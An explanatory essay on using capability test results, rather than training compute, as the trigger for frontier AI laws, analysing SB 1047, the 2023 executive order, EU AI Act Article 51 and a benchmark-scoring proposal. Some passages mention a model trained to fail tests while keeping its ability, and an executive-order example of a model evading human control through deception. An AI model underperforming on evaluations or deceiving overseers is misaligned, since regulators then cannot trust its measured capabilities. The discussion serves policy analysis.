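# Capability test results as a trigger for AI regulation

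## What a regulatory trigger does, and why test results are proposed for it

A regulatory trigger is the fact about an AI model, or about the company developing it, that makes a set of legal duties apply. In most laws on advanced AI, that fact is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists the same figure for New York and Illinois and a lower one for the European Union, whose AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. Under a capability trigger, the duties apply when the model reaches a stated result in tests of what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

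Both kinds of trigger are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group advising the state, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever is above it. US banking law does this with $250 billion of assets, and the Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties. A threshold is always somewhat crude, since most risks rise gradually while a law either applies or doesn't. But companies have to be able to tell where the threshold is. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that when they can't, some companies overcomply out of caution, while others unintentionally fall short and face punishment.

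### Coverage and duties

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, split the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks those models out, at what value of the metric, and what to require of the models above it. The first four determine which models the rule covers. The requirements are a separate choice, and governments using the same kind of trigger have chosen differently. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how they protected the model and share the results of their safety tests. Above 10^25 operations, the EU also requires developers to test their models, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

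California sorts frontier AI developers into two tiers. *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, from the California Department of Technology, defines a "frontier developer" by training compute alone and a "large frontier developer" as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. The strictest rules apply only to large frontier developers.

A legislature could therefore keep every duty in the Californian statute and change only the trigger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a trigger based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, and leave open whether the duties should be light or strict. But the choice of trigger and the choice of duties affect each other. Heim and Koessler would attach only light, provisional duties to a crude metric and keep burdensome, lasting ones for a metric more closely tied to the risk.

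*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the available metrics by whether they describe the developer (such as headcount), the cost of making the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as test scores), or its impact on the public. The report advises starting with the purpose of the law. If that purpose is to discourage misuse of dangerous capabilities, it suggests that sorting developers by test results for those capabilities may be appropriate.

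### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP is a total, and is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year.

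Laws and proposals differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would include only the main training run, called pre-training. California's statute adds fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, and a recital to the EU's act adds the compute used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point should count twice. These questions mattered little when the later stages took around 1 percent of the total, but by 2025 industry observers put them at 10 to 20 percent, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. That share is still small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, but it could determine whether a model close to one of them crosses it.

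### Measuring what a model can do

Suppose testers collect 100 small computer programs, each with one hidden security flaw. They give a model one program at a time and ask it to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. The model scores a point each time its code works. The fixed set of tasks and the scoring rule together form a benchmark. Running the model through the benchmark is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do as distinct from what it tends to do. Many models will refuse to write attack code. A refusal reflects the model's tendencies, so testers have to get past it before the score can measure ability.

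A capability trigger could then read: the duties apply to any model that solves at least 60 of the 100 programs.

Suppose the testers run the same model three times. On the first run, it sees only the text of each program and gets one try, and it solves 20. For the second run, they put it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. It can now execute the program, read the error messages and keep notes, and it solves 45. Before the third run, they train it further on similar problems, and they allow it ten tries at each program. It solves 70. This effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation.

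These scores are invented, but real effects of this kind are large. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and they note that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answers substantially. In the example, the law's threshold of 60 can't determine whether a model is covered unless the law also specifies which harness and how much elicitation the testers must use.

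Capability evaluations can also take the form of red-teaming, in which experts probe a model more freely and in more depth than a benchmark does, often in a single field such as biology. This can reveal abilities that a fixed set of tasks would miss. But the results depend more on the experts' judgement, which makes them harder to compare with a cut-off in a statute.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

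Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure and what they are for. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train the model. They regard it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, and in their scheme it is mainly used to decide when a developer needs additional safety measures. A risk threshold directly sets how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. In the security example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

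Other industries already use risk thresholds. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would ideally guide decisions about AI too, but consider the approach immature because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for AI with much confidence. Capability is easier to evaluate, but it is an imperfect proxy for risk because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society defends itself. Training compute is less direct still, because it is a proxy for capability. Choosing a capability threshold still requires a judgement about risk, since a regulator who sets it at 60 out of 100 accepts the danger from a model that scores 59. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for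 Artificial Intelligence*, observe that such thresholds can include an implicit tolerance for risk.

Most existing capability thresholds come from companies. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework that lists certain capabilities, in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the protections the company will put in place before a model reaches them. Companies use these thresholds to decide on safeguards. Whether a law covers a company does not depend on them, and crossing one creates no legal duty by itself.

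A legislature also could not simply copy companies' thresholds. A company sets its threshold at the point where a model needs stronger protection. A law usually has to apply earlier because, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, much of its value lies in letting the government and the public learn about dangerous capabilities before they are fully present. If companies had to report test results only once a model reached their own thresholds, the first report would arrive when the safeguards should already be in place.

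### What a trigger needs

Heim and Koessler name several properties that make a metric useful as a trigger. It should track risk, be cheap and easy to measure, and be hard to evade. Developers should be able to tell before training begins whether their model will meet the trigger, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. The table gives Heim and Koessler's ratings, which they call a first pass.

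| Property | Training compute | Capability test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracks risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium |
| Hard to evade | High | Low to medium |
| Known before training | Yes, as an estimate | No |
| Checkable from outside | High | Medium |

Test results do best only on the first row, but that row matters most, because a cheap and verifiable metric is of little use if it picks out the wrong models.

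Tests get a low mark for evasion because a developer can lower a model's score on the 100 programs by training it to fail some of them, while keeping the ability intact. Cutting training compute, by contrast, produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler criticize tests more strongly in their text than in their table. They describe capability as difficult to measure and verify, largely because a failed test does not prove that the ability is absent.

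They also say the metric should rise with the developer's resources. They estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing and one of 10^25 about $7 million, so a compute threshold exempts most small firms without a special rule. They rate test results slightly lower on this point because a trigger based on them would cover a small firm with a very capable model.

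The last row of the table is in dispute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests nearly the opposite, that outsiders may be able to reproduce a test result, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who the outsider is. Heim and Koessler have in mind a cloud company that rents out the chips and can count their use without seeing anything confidential. A university lab can't count chip use, but it can run the 100 programs itself if the model is on sale. The cloud company can't check a developer that uses its own data centre, and the lab can't test a model that the developer hasn't released.

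Some of these properties are now written into California law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the statute's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can know before training or deployment that the law covers them, how complex that determination is, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. Heim and Koessler rate training compute highest on all three. But the review must also ensure that the definitions reflect technological developments, where compute is weakest. In *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues want policymakers to weigh flexibility too.

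### The case for looking past compute

Test results are proposed as a trigger because training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. Training compute also leaves out gains from tools and harnesses, and from letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet in their judgement it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that same month. Ansari (2026) estimates in *Beyond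 Training* that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. A test captures all of these gains, provided that the testers give the model the same tools and time as its users do.

It is less certain how far training compute and capability have diverged. Ansari's factor of 100 is only an illustration. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the same argument about extra reasoning time but adds that many current techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more computing doesn't help. Writing in mid-2024, Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute, though the later results from o1-mini count somewhat against them. A compute threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado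 cites a projection by Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If that is right, a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover many that are far from the frontier.

Tests would not necessarily do better than compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept most of the case against compute, but they also reject a trigger that names dangerous properties directly, at least for now, because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and because such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the trigger should depend on the developer instead. Heim and Koessler would keep compute and use it to decide which models to test. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a capability-based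 definition and keep it current. The EU already does something similar by defining its category by comparison with the most advanced models.

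## Defining covered models by comparison with other models

A law can name a group of models and cover any other model that performs as well as they do on capability tests. Legislators then don't have to choose a benchmark or a cut-off score that would soon go out of date. But someone still has to decide which tests count and how close a model's results must be to those of the named group.

Such a rule can use an equivalence clause, which covers any model that performs as well as models the law already covers, usually those above a compute threshold. California's bill SB 1047 had one for its first four months. The EU's AI Act instead compares each model with the most advanced ones available, so its standard rises as they improve.

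### California's equivalence clause

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in February 2024. The bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down before training a "covered model", unless it could show that the model was safe. As introduced, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models. It also covered models that fell short on one particular benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability".

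The clause was meant to keep the bill from going out of date. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, reports concerns that more efficient training would soon make 10^26 operations a poor measure. With the clause, the bill would still cover a dangerous model that took less compute to train.

By mid-April Wiener had reworded the definition. The amended text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if it was trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to show "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The comparison used common benchmarks of general performance.

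Several parts of this wording would have been hard to apply consistently. "Reasonably be expected" calls for a forecast, so a developer could apply the clause before training, when most of the duties began. But two developers with the same plans could reasonably make different forecasts. The clause also sets no margin for "similar". If the comparison model solves 60 of the 100 security problems in the earlier example, it is unclear whether a model that solves 55 would count.

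The words "in 2024" set a permanent level of performance, even though the clause included no score. Training methods improve, so 10^26 operations should produce a better model in 2027 than in 2024. Without the date, the standard would have risen every year.

Nobody could have measured that level directly, because the comparison model was hypothetical. Wiener told the committee that the largest models to date had probably used only about 10^25 operations. According to Maldonado, the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Anyone applying the clause would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to estimate how a 2024 model of that size would have scored.

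The clause also left open who would choose the benchmarks. The February text had referred the question to industry best practice and standards organisations, but the later wording dropped this. The Senate Judiciary Committee complained that the clause was unclear and asked who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used". LawAI considers what would happen if Congress passed a statute with the same wording and an agency settled the question by announcing each year how much compute qualified. Unless the statute explicitly gave the agency that power, developers could challenge the figure in court. Such a challenge has been more likely to succeed since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

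The April wording tied expected performance to the amount of compute used in training, which may also have created a loophole. A distilled model can perform far better than its own training compute would suggest, so its developer could have argued that the clause did not apply, even though it was meant to cover efficient models of this sort.

SB 1047 also used comparison to exempt models. A developer could claim an exemption for a covered model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or lower than another exempt model. The April text added a requirement that the new model not have greater general capability. If many models had surpassed the 2024 standard by 2027 and proved harmless, new models would still be covered, but the developer of a weaker one could avoid most of the duties by pointing to a stronger, harmless one.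 *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary from June 2024, praises the exemption as an excellent way to handle false positives.

### Why the clause disappeared

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that the definition offered "little to no certainty" and would be obsolete within a year. They also objected that it treated size as risk, when a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The objection about size is fair for the compute threshold but weaker for the equivalence clause, which could cover models below the threshold. It still has some force there, because the clause compared general performance, while the bill was meant to address specific dangers, such as help with making weapons. Wiener conceded in his own statement to the committee that compute predicts average performance well but performance on any single task less well.

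Other critics feared that the clause would eventually cover smaller and smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and modify, had a related complaint. A critic quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) objected to "undefined benchmarks" and thought the bill would freeze open-source development at its 2024 level. That article appeared in August, two months after the clause was removed.

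The Senate passed the bill in May with the clause intact. The California Legislature's text of 5 June removed it and added a condition that the training compute must have cost more than $100 million. LawAI points out that the performance clause had widened the class of covered models, whereas the cost condition narrowed it. Meeting either of the two original tests had been enough, but a model now had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost threshold.

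The new wording also reversed how the law's reach would change over time. The old wording would have covered more models each year as efficiency improved, but *SB 1047 Is Weakened* argues that the new wording would have made the law weaker, because falling prices would let developers use more compute before spending $100 million. The commentary predicts that this would begin within the year, citing a rough estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on rented older chips. LawAI thought such a run still cost more than $100 million, so the cost condition made no difference in the short term. The commentary calls the bill "severely weakened", but one reader preferred "mildly weakened" because the bill would still have covered the five companies most likely to build dangerous models first.

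Wiener could have answered the complaints about vagueness by naming the benchmarks, the margin and the body responsible. But more precise wording would not have satisfied critics who objected to covering small models, because the clause was meant to cover small models that perform like large ones.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order also defined models by capability, and its definition referred more directly to danger. According to LawAI, a "dual-use foundation model" had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting security flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception.

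A model qualified even if it only "could be easily modified" to perform at that level, and even if the developer sold it with safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. The model also needed at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so a small model with the same dangerous skills was not covered.

The order didn't say what performance would count as "high". It named no test or comparison model, so developers couldn't check whether their models met the definition. The capability definition described what the government was worried about, but in practice a compute threshold determined who had to report. The order required the Department of Commerce to write a technical definition for the reporting duties. Until it did, the 10^26 compute threshold applied, lowered to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such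 as DNA.

### The most advanced models as the standard

The EU's AI Act includes its comparison with the frontier in the operative definition. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the text as of July 2026, and that summer's amendments to the Act did not change the wording. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), a model is also in this class if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those. The Commission can make this decision, called a designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Under a separate paragraph, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

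Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the definition. Neither sets a numerical threshold, and almost every word of the definition is ambiguous.

The word "match" is ambiguous when models are tested in more than one field. Suppose the leading model scores 90 on a cybersecurity benchmark and 60 on a biology benchmark, while a new model scores 50 and 70. The new model beats the leader in biology, but its average is lower, at 60 against 75. If a model had to equal the best score in every field, neither would qualify, because even the leader falls short in biology. The first draft of SB 1047 addressed this problem with its sentence about models that fall short on one benchmark. The EU's definition doesn't specify whether a match in one field is enough, or whether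 a model one point behind the leader matches it, so on the strictest reading the class could shrink to a single model.

"Recorded" implies that someone has tested the leading models and written down the results, but the Act does not specify who does this or under what conditions. As in the earlier security example, a score depends heavily on the harness and the number of attempts. A developer could make its model look further behind the leading models by comparing its result from a single attempt with a rival's best result after heavy elicitation.

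A stronger model that a company keeps for internal research probably doesn't raise the standard either. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that exclusion also applies to the models used for comparison, the most capable models on the market set the standard.

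The phrase "most advanced" does not specify a date or a number of models. The European Commission has addressed the date in a set of questions and answers on general-purpose models, which describes systemic risk as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. On this reading, the comparison is with the best models today, not with those of 2024, when the Act became law. How many models count as the most advanced remains open. A test against the best three would cover far fewer models than one against the best twenty.

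"Equivalent" is the loosest of these terms. Article 51(1)(b) refers to an impact equivalent to what is set out in point (a), but point (a) mentions only capabilities. The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII when it decides whether a model qualifies. According to LawAI, these include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Recital 111 also mentions the kinds of input and output a model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use. None of these has a stated weight. The Commission could apparently designate a model that trails others on every benchmark but has a very large number of users, so point (b) is only partly a capability trigger.

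The recital also makes a different comparison from the article. It refers to capabilities or impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", meaning the compute threshold. The difference hardly mattered in early 2024, because the largest known models had been trained with about 10^25 operations and were also the most advanced. But a model today could easily equal an old one trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations and still be far behind the frontier. The Commission would have trouble designating such a model for its capabilities under the article's wording, but not under the recital's. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so the article's wording should prevail if they conflict.

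Developers face this uncertainty before the Commission does. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A provider whose model is below the compute threshold therefore has to judge for itself whether the model matches the most advanced ones.

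The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class. The Commission's page on Article 51 lists no models, and it is unconfirmed whether the Commission has ever designated one under point (b).

### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Suppose a law covers every model within 10 points of the highest score on this index. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score, 150.0, so the law would have covered models scoring 140.0 or above. When GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, the threshold would have risen to 151.3. GPT-5 would then have been 1.3 points below the threshold, and OpenAI's duties for it would have ended even though the model had not changed.

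The table compares this with a fixed threshold at 140, the level at which both rules start. The last row is invented.

| Model and date | Score | Fixed threshold at 140 | Within 10 points of the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Covered | Covered |
| GPT-5, April 2026 | 150.0 | Covered | Not covered |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.3 | Covered | Covered |
| A new model, May 2026 | 151.0 | Covered | Not covered |

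The new model in the last row is slightly more capable than GPT-5. OpenAI had duties for GPT-5 from the day of its release, but the new model's developer never has any, only because its model came out nine months later. This would benefit smaller developers, who usually trail the leaders.

The width of the band largely determines how long duties last. The best score rose by 11.3 points in about eight months. If that pace continued, a model that set a new record would stay in the class for about seven months under a 10-point band and a little over a year under a 20-point band. Under the 10-point band, a developer's duties could end before it completed an annual review of its safety protocol.

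OpenAI also made both of the real models in the table. By releasing the stronger one, it would have ended its own duties for the weaker one, along with those of any competitor whose model scored between 140.0 and 151.3. If one company's model scored more than 10 points above everyone else's, the law would cover that company alone. The second-best model would then be exempt, even if it was more capable than any model the law had covered the year before.

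The Act is less mechanical than this invented rule. Point (a) has no band, and a model the Commission has designated leaves the class only if its developer makes a request based on new reasons and the Commission agrees. Still, any test that compares models with the current best should have the same result. Either older models leave the class as the frontier moves, or the regulator keeps them in it for some reason other than the comparison.

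### Fixed and moving thresholds

One objection to a moving threshold is that it stops covering models that are as dangerous as they ever were. If GPT-5 could help a criminal break into a company's network in August 2025, it could still do so the following April, even if a better model had come out by then.

Defenders of a moving threshold can reply that the ability now does less harm. Security teams use the same models as attackers, and once they have found and patched a flaw, a model's skill at exploiting it is of little use. This argument is plausible for software that updates itself, but weaker for hospitals and factories that run old systems for years, and weaker still for biology, where new vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than a software patch. An index of general capability would remove all the duties attached to a model at once, regardless of how far defences had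 advanced in each field.

They can also reply that similar models are already available, so controlling one more achieves little. SB 1047 adopted a version of this idea by counting a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to a covered model. The June amendment limited this comparison to covered models that did not qualify for the exemption, so a capability no longer counted as hazardous if someone could get the same help just as easily from an exempt model.

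The baseline for comparison rises with every release. A model evaluator, commenting under *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, feared that a new model would have to be measurably more dangerous than any already released to be covered. The evaluator believed that some published open models already gave bad actors a little help. If each new model adds only a little more, none may ever differ enough from earlier models to count as dangerous, even when the total increase is large.

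The argument from availability also depends on whether the other models are available with safeguards. If anyone can download a model as capable as GPT-5 without safeguards, there is not much point in regulating GPT-5. But in the worked example, a single release exempts every model between 140.0 and 151.3 from the law, which may have been the reason their developers guarded them against theft and misuse. The fact that these models were widely available under controls does not justify lifting the controls from all of them at once.

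A better defence of the moving threshold is that regulators learn more about a model over time. LawAI notes that one of the main reasons for regulating frontier models separately is that their capabilities are hard to predict. That reason weakens as regulators become familiar with a model, so the model can leave the class. LawAI compares this with the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires a licence to manufacture a "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of chemicals made in the United States. A chemical on the list may still be poisonous, but other rules can deal with that.

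A model's capability relative to the frontier is only a rough proxy for how well regulators know it. They may know a leading model well after months of testing but know almost nothing about a weaker one from an obscure developer. LawAI expects that a definition based on familiarity would need either a proxy like this or a regulator with the power to sort models by a set procedure.

A fixed threshold avoids releasing dangerous models from regulation, but it covers more models every year. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and a steep rise after that. The growth has come sooner at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission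 to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The result is odd because the Act defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, yet presumes that dozens of models belong to it.

A fixed performance standard, like the one in SB 1047, would probably have expanded the set of covered models even faster. It applied alongside the compute threshold, so it could only add models, and the cost of reaching 2024 performance falls as methods improve. Unlike a compute threshold, it would not have missed models that became dangerous with less compute. It would have erred almost entirely by covering too many models, which is why the exemption mattered.

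Overcoverage burdens regulators as well as companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written after the performance clause was removed, describes a possible future in which models trained with 10^26 operations are harmless and others are trained with a thousand times as much compute. Rigorously testing all the smaller models might then make no sense and could overwhelm the state's new AI office. The committee also thought it possible that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be dangerous. Its solution was to let the office adjust the compute figures from 2027.

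American export controls show the risk of relying on such adjustments. In the 1990s the government restricted sales of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations they could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon became that fast. According to LawAI, the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly, the unit of measurement eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". A threshold tied to the fastest computers available would have risen automatically, whether or not the older machines had become safe to sell.

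The choice therefore depends on the duty. A moving threshold suits the duty to test a new model and report the results, because nobody yet knows what the model can do, and repeating the tests on a familiar model reveals less. A fixed standard is safer for duties to protect a model against theft or misuse, because the model could still do harm until defences catch up, however many better models have appeared. Those duties would be lifted only after a regulator had examined the model and decided that the danger had passed.

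## Turning test scores into a legal threshold

The EU's AI Act covers models that match "the most advanced" ones but gives no method for measuring a match. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer a formula that turns "as capable as" into a number a developer can calculate, which neither SB 1047 nor the AI Act does. They wrote as external experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and their proposal is not the Commission's position. They also leave open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

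### From four benchmarks to one score

The method starts with a basket of benchmarks, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPQA-diamond is a set of science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval tests programming. The last two, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, test whether a model can use tools to work through longer software tasks. Because these two are expensive to run, developers would use only part of each.

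To qualify for the basket, a benchmark should be widely accepted and public, and require no more than about $1,000 or three days of one person's work. It should test general abilities or an ability that the other benchmarks miss. The proposal excludes saturated benchmarks, which it defines as those where the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

The worked example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models. A ten-point lead means more on a benchmark where most models score about the same than on one where they vary widely, so the scores first have to be standardised. This means subtracting the average score on each benchmark from each model's score, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A standardised score of 0 is average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

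The next step is to decide how much each benchmark should count. A chart could show each model as a dot, with its mathematics score along the bottom and its programming score up the side. Models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, so the dots would form a long cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along it captures as much of the difference between models as a single number can. The same method works with four benchmarks, where the chart would have four dimensions. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this position as the model's general capability. They took the approach from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who used it in 2024 to relate benchmark results to training compute.

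In the example, the four standardised benchmarks have almost equal weights, between 0.23 and 0.26. To calculate a model's overall score from ordinary scores, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, a developer multiplies its MMLU-Pro result by 2.60, its GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, its MATH-level-5 result by 2.30 and its HumanEval result by 1.98, then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

GPQA has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together. Subtracting 5.25 puts the average model at zero.

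The threshold is the score of a reference model, a named model that the regulator considers borderline. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Nine of the 33 models score at least that high, but only two score at least as high as o1-preview, so the choice of reference model has a large effect. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and would leave the real choice to the enforcement authority, since it depends on law, policy and risk. By July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They also recommend reviewing the threshold every six months.

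The formula resolves one of the ambiguities in the AI Act. A model no longer has to match the leaders in every field, because a high score on one benchmark can make up for a low score on another.

They also describe a simpler version, in which the score is the plain average of the benchmark results and the threshold is the reference model's average. The authority could instead set its own weights. They expect the simpler version to lose very little accuracy and recommend it if the authority wants a method that a wide audience can follow.

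### Sparing weak models the expensive tests

Most models are clearly below the frontier, and running the whole basket on them would waste money. The proposal therefore has three steps:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65 percent is out.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The minimum scores are 40 and 45 percent.
3. The developer runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

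The percentages are only illustrative, but they work well on the study's data. Nineteen of the 33 models drop out after the first step, and none of those scored higher overall than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 was among the nineteen because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer.

The second step does not make clear whether a model is excluded if it misses one minimum or only if it misses both. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B misses only the GPQA minimum, and Claude 3 Opus misses only the mathematics minimum. Both are far below the final threshold, so the ambiguity makes no difference here, but a statute would need to specify which rule applies.

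### Four science questions

GPT-4o's nearest neighbour below the threshold is Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. With GPT-4o's results, the formula gives:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.977

The same calculation for Mistral Large gives 0.926. Hobbhahn and colleagues list slightly higher values, 0.993 and 0.942, because they calculated them before rounding the multipliers. This small discrepancy would matter in a statute, because a developer using the published formula would find that GPT-4o falls below the threshold it defines. The law would have to give more decimal places or specify how to round.

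The gap between the two models is 0.051 either way. The table shows where it comes from.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Effect on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 0.697 | +0.099 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 0.419 | +0.065 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 0.556 | −0.184 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 0.866 | +0.071 |
| Total | | | +0.051 |

Mistral Large is clearly better than GPT-4o at mathematics and somewhat worse at everything else. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.27 ÷ 198, or about 0.0165, to the overall score. Three more correct answers would have raised Mistral Large's score to 0.9915, which is above the threshold if the law rounds it to 0.99 but below it if the law uses 0.993. A fourth would have put the score above the threshold in both cases. The GPQA-diamond scores correspond to 87 correct answers for GPT-4o and 83 for Mistral Large,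 so the gap on this one benchmark was enough to decide the classification.

A difference of four questions is well within the range of chance. The 198 questions are a sample of all the questions of this kind that someone could have written, and each model would have scored a little higher or lower on another sample. If a model can answer a share *p* of all such questions, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For GPT-4o on GPQA, this is √(0.439 × 0.561 ÷ 198), which is 3.5 percentage points, or about seven questions.

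Multiplying by 3.27 gives a standard error of about 0.115 in the overall score, more than twice the gap between the two models. Including HumanEval, which has 164 problems, raises the standard error to about 0.12. If Mistral Large's true score were 0.942 and testers gave it new questions of the same difficulty, it would score above the threshold about one time in three.

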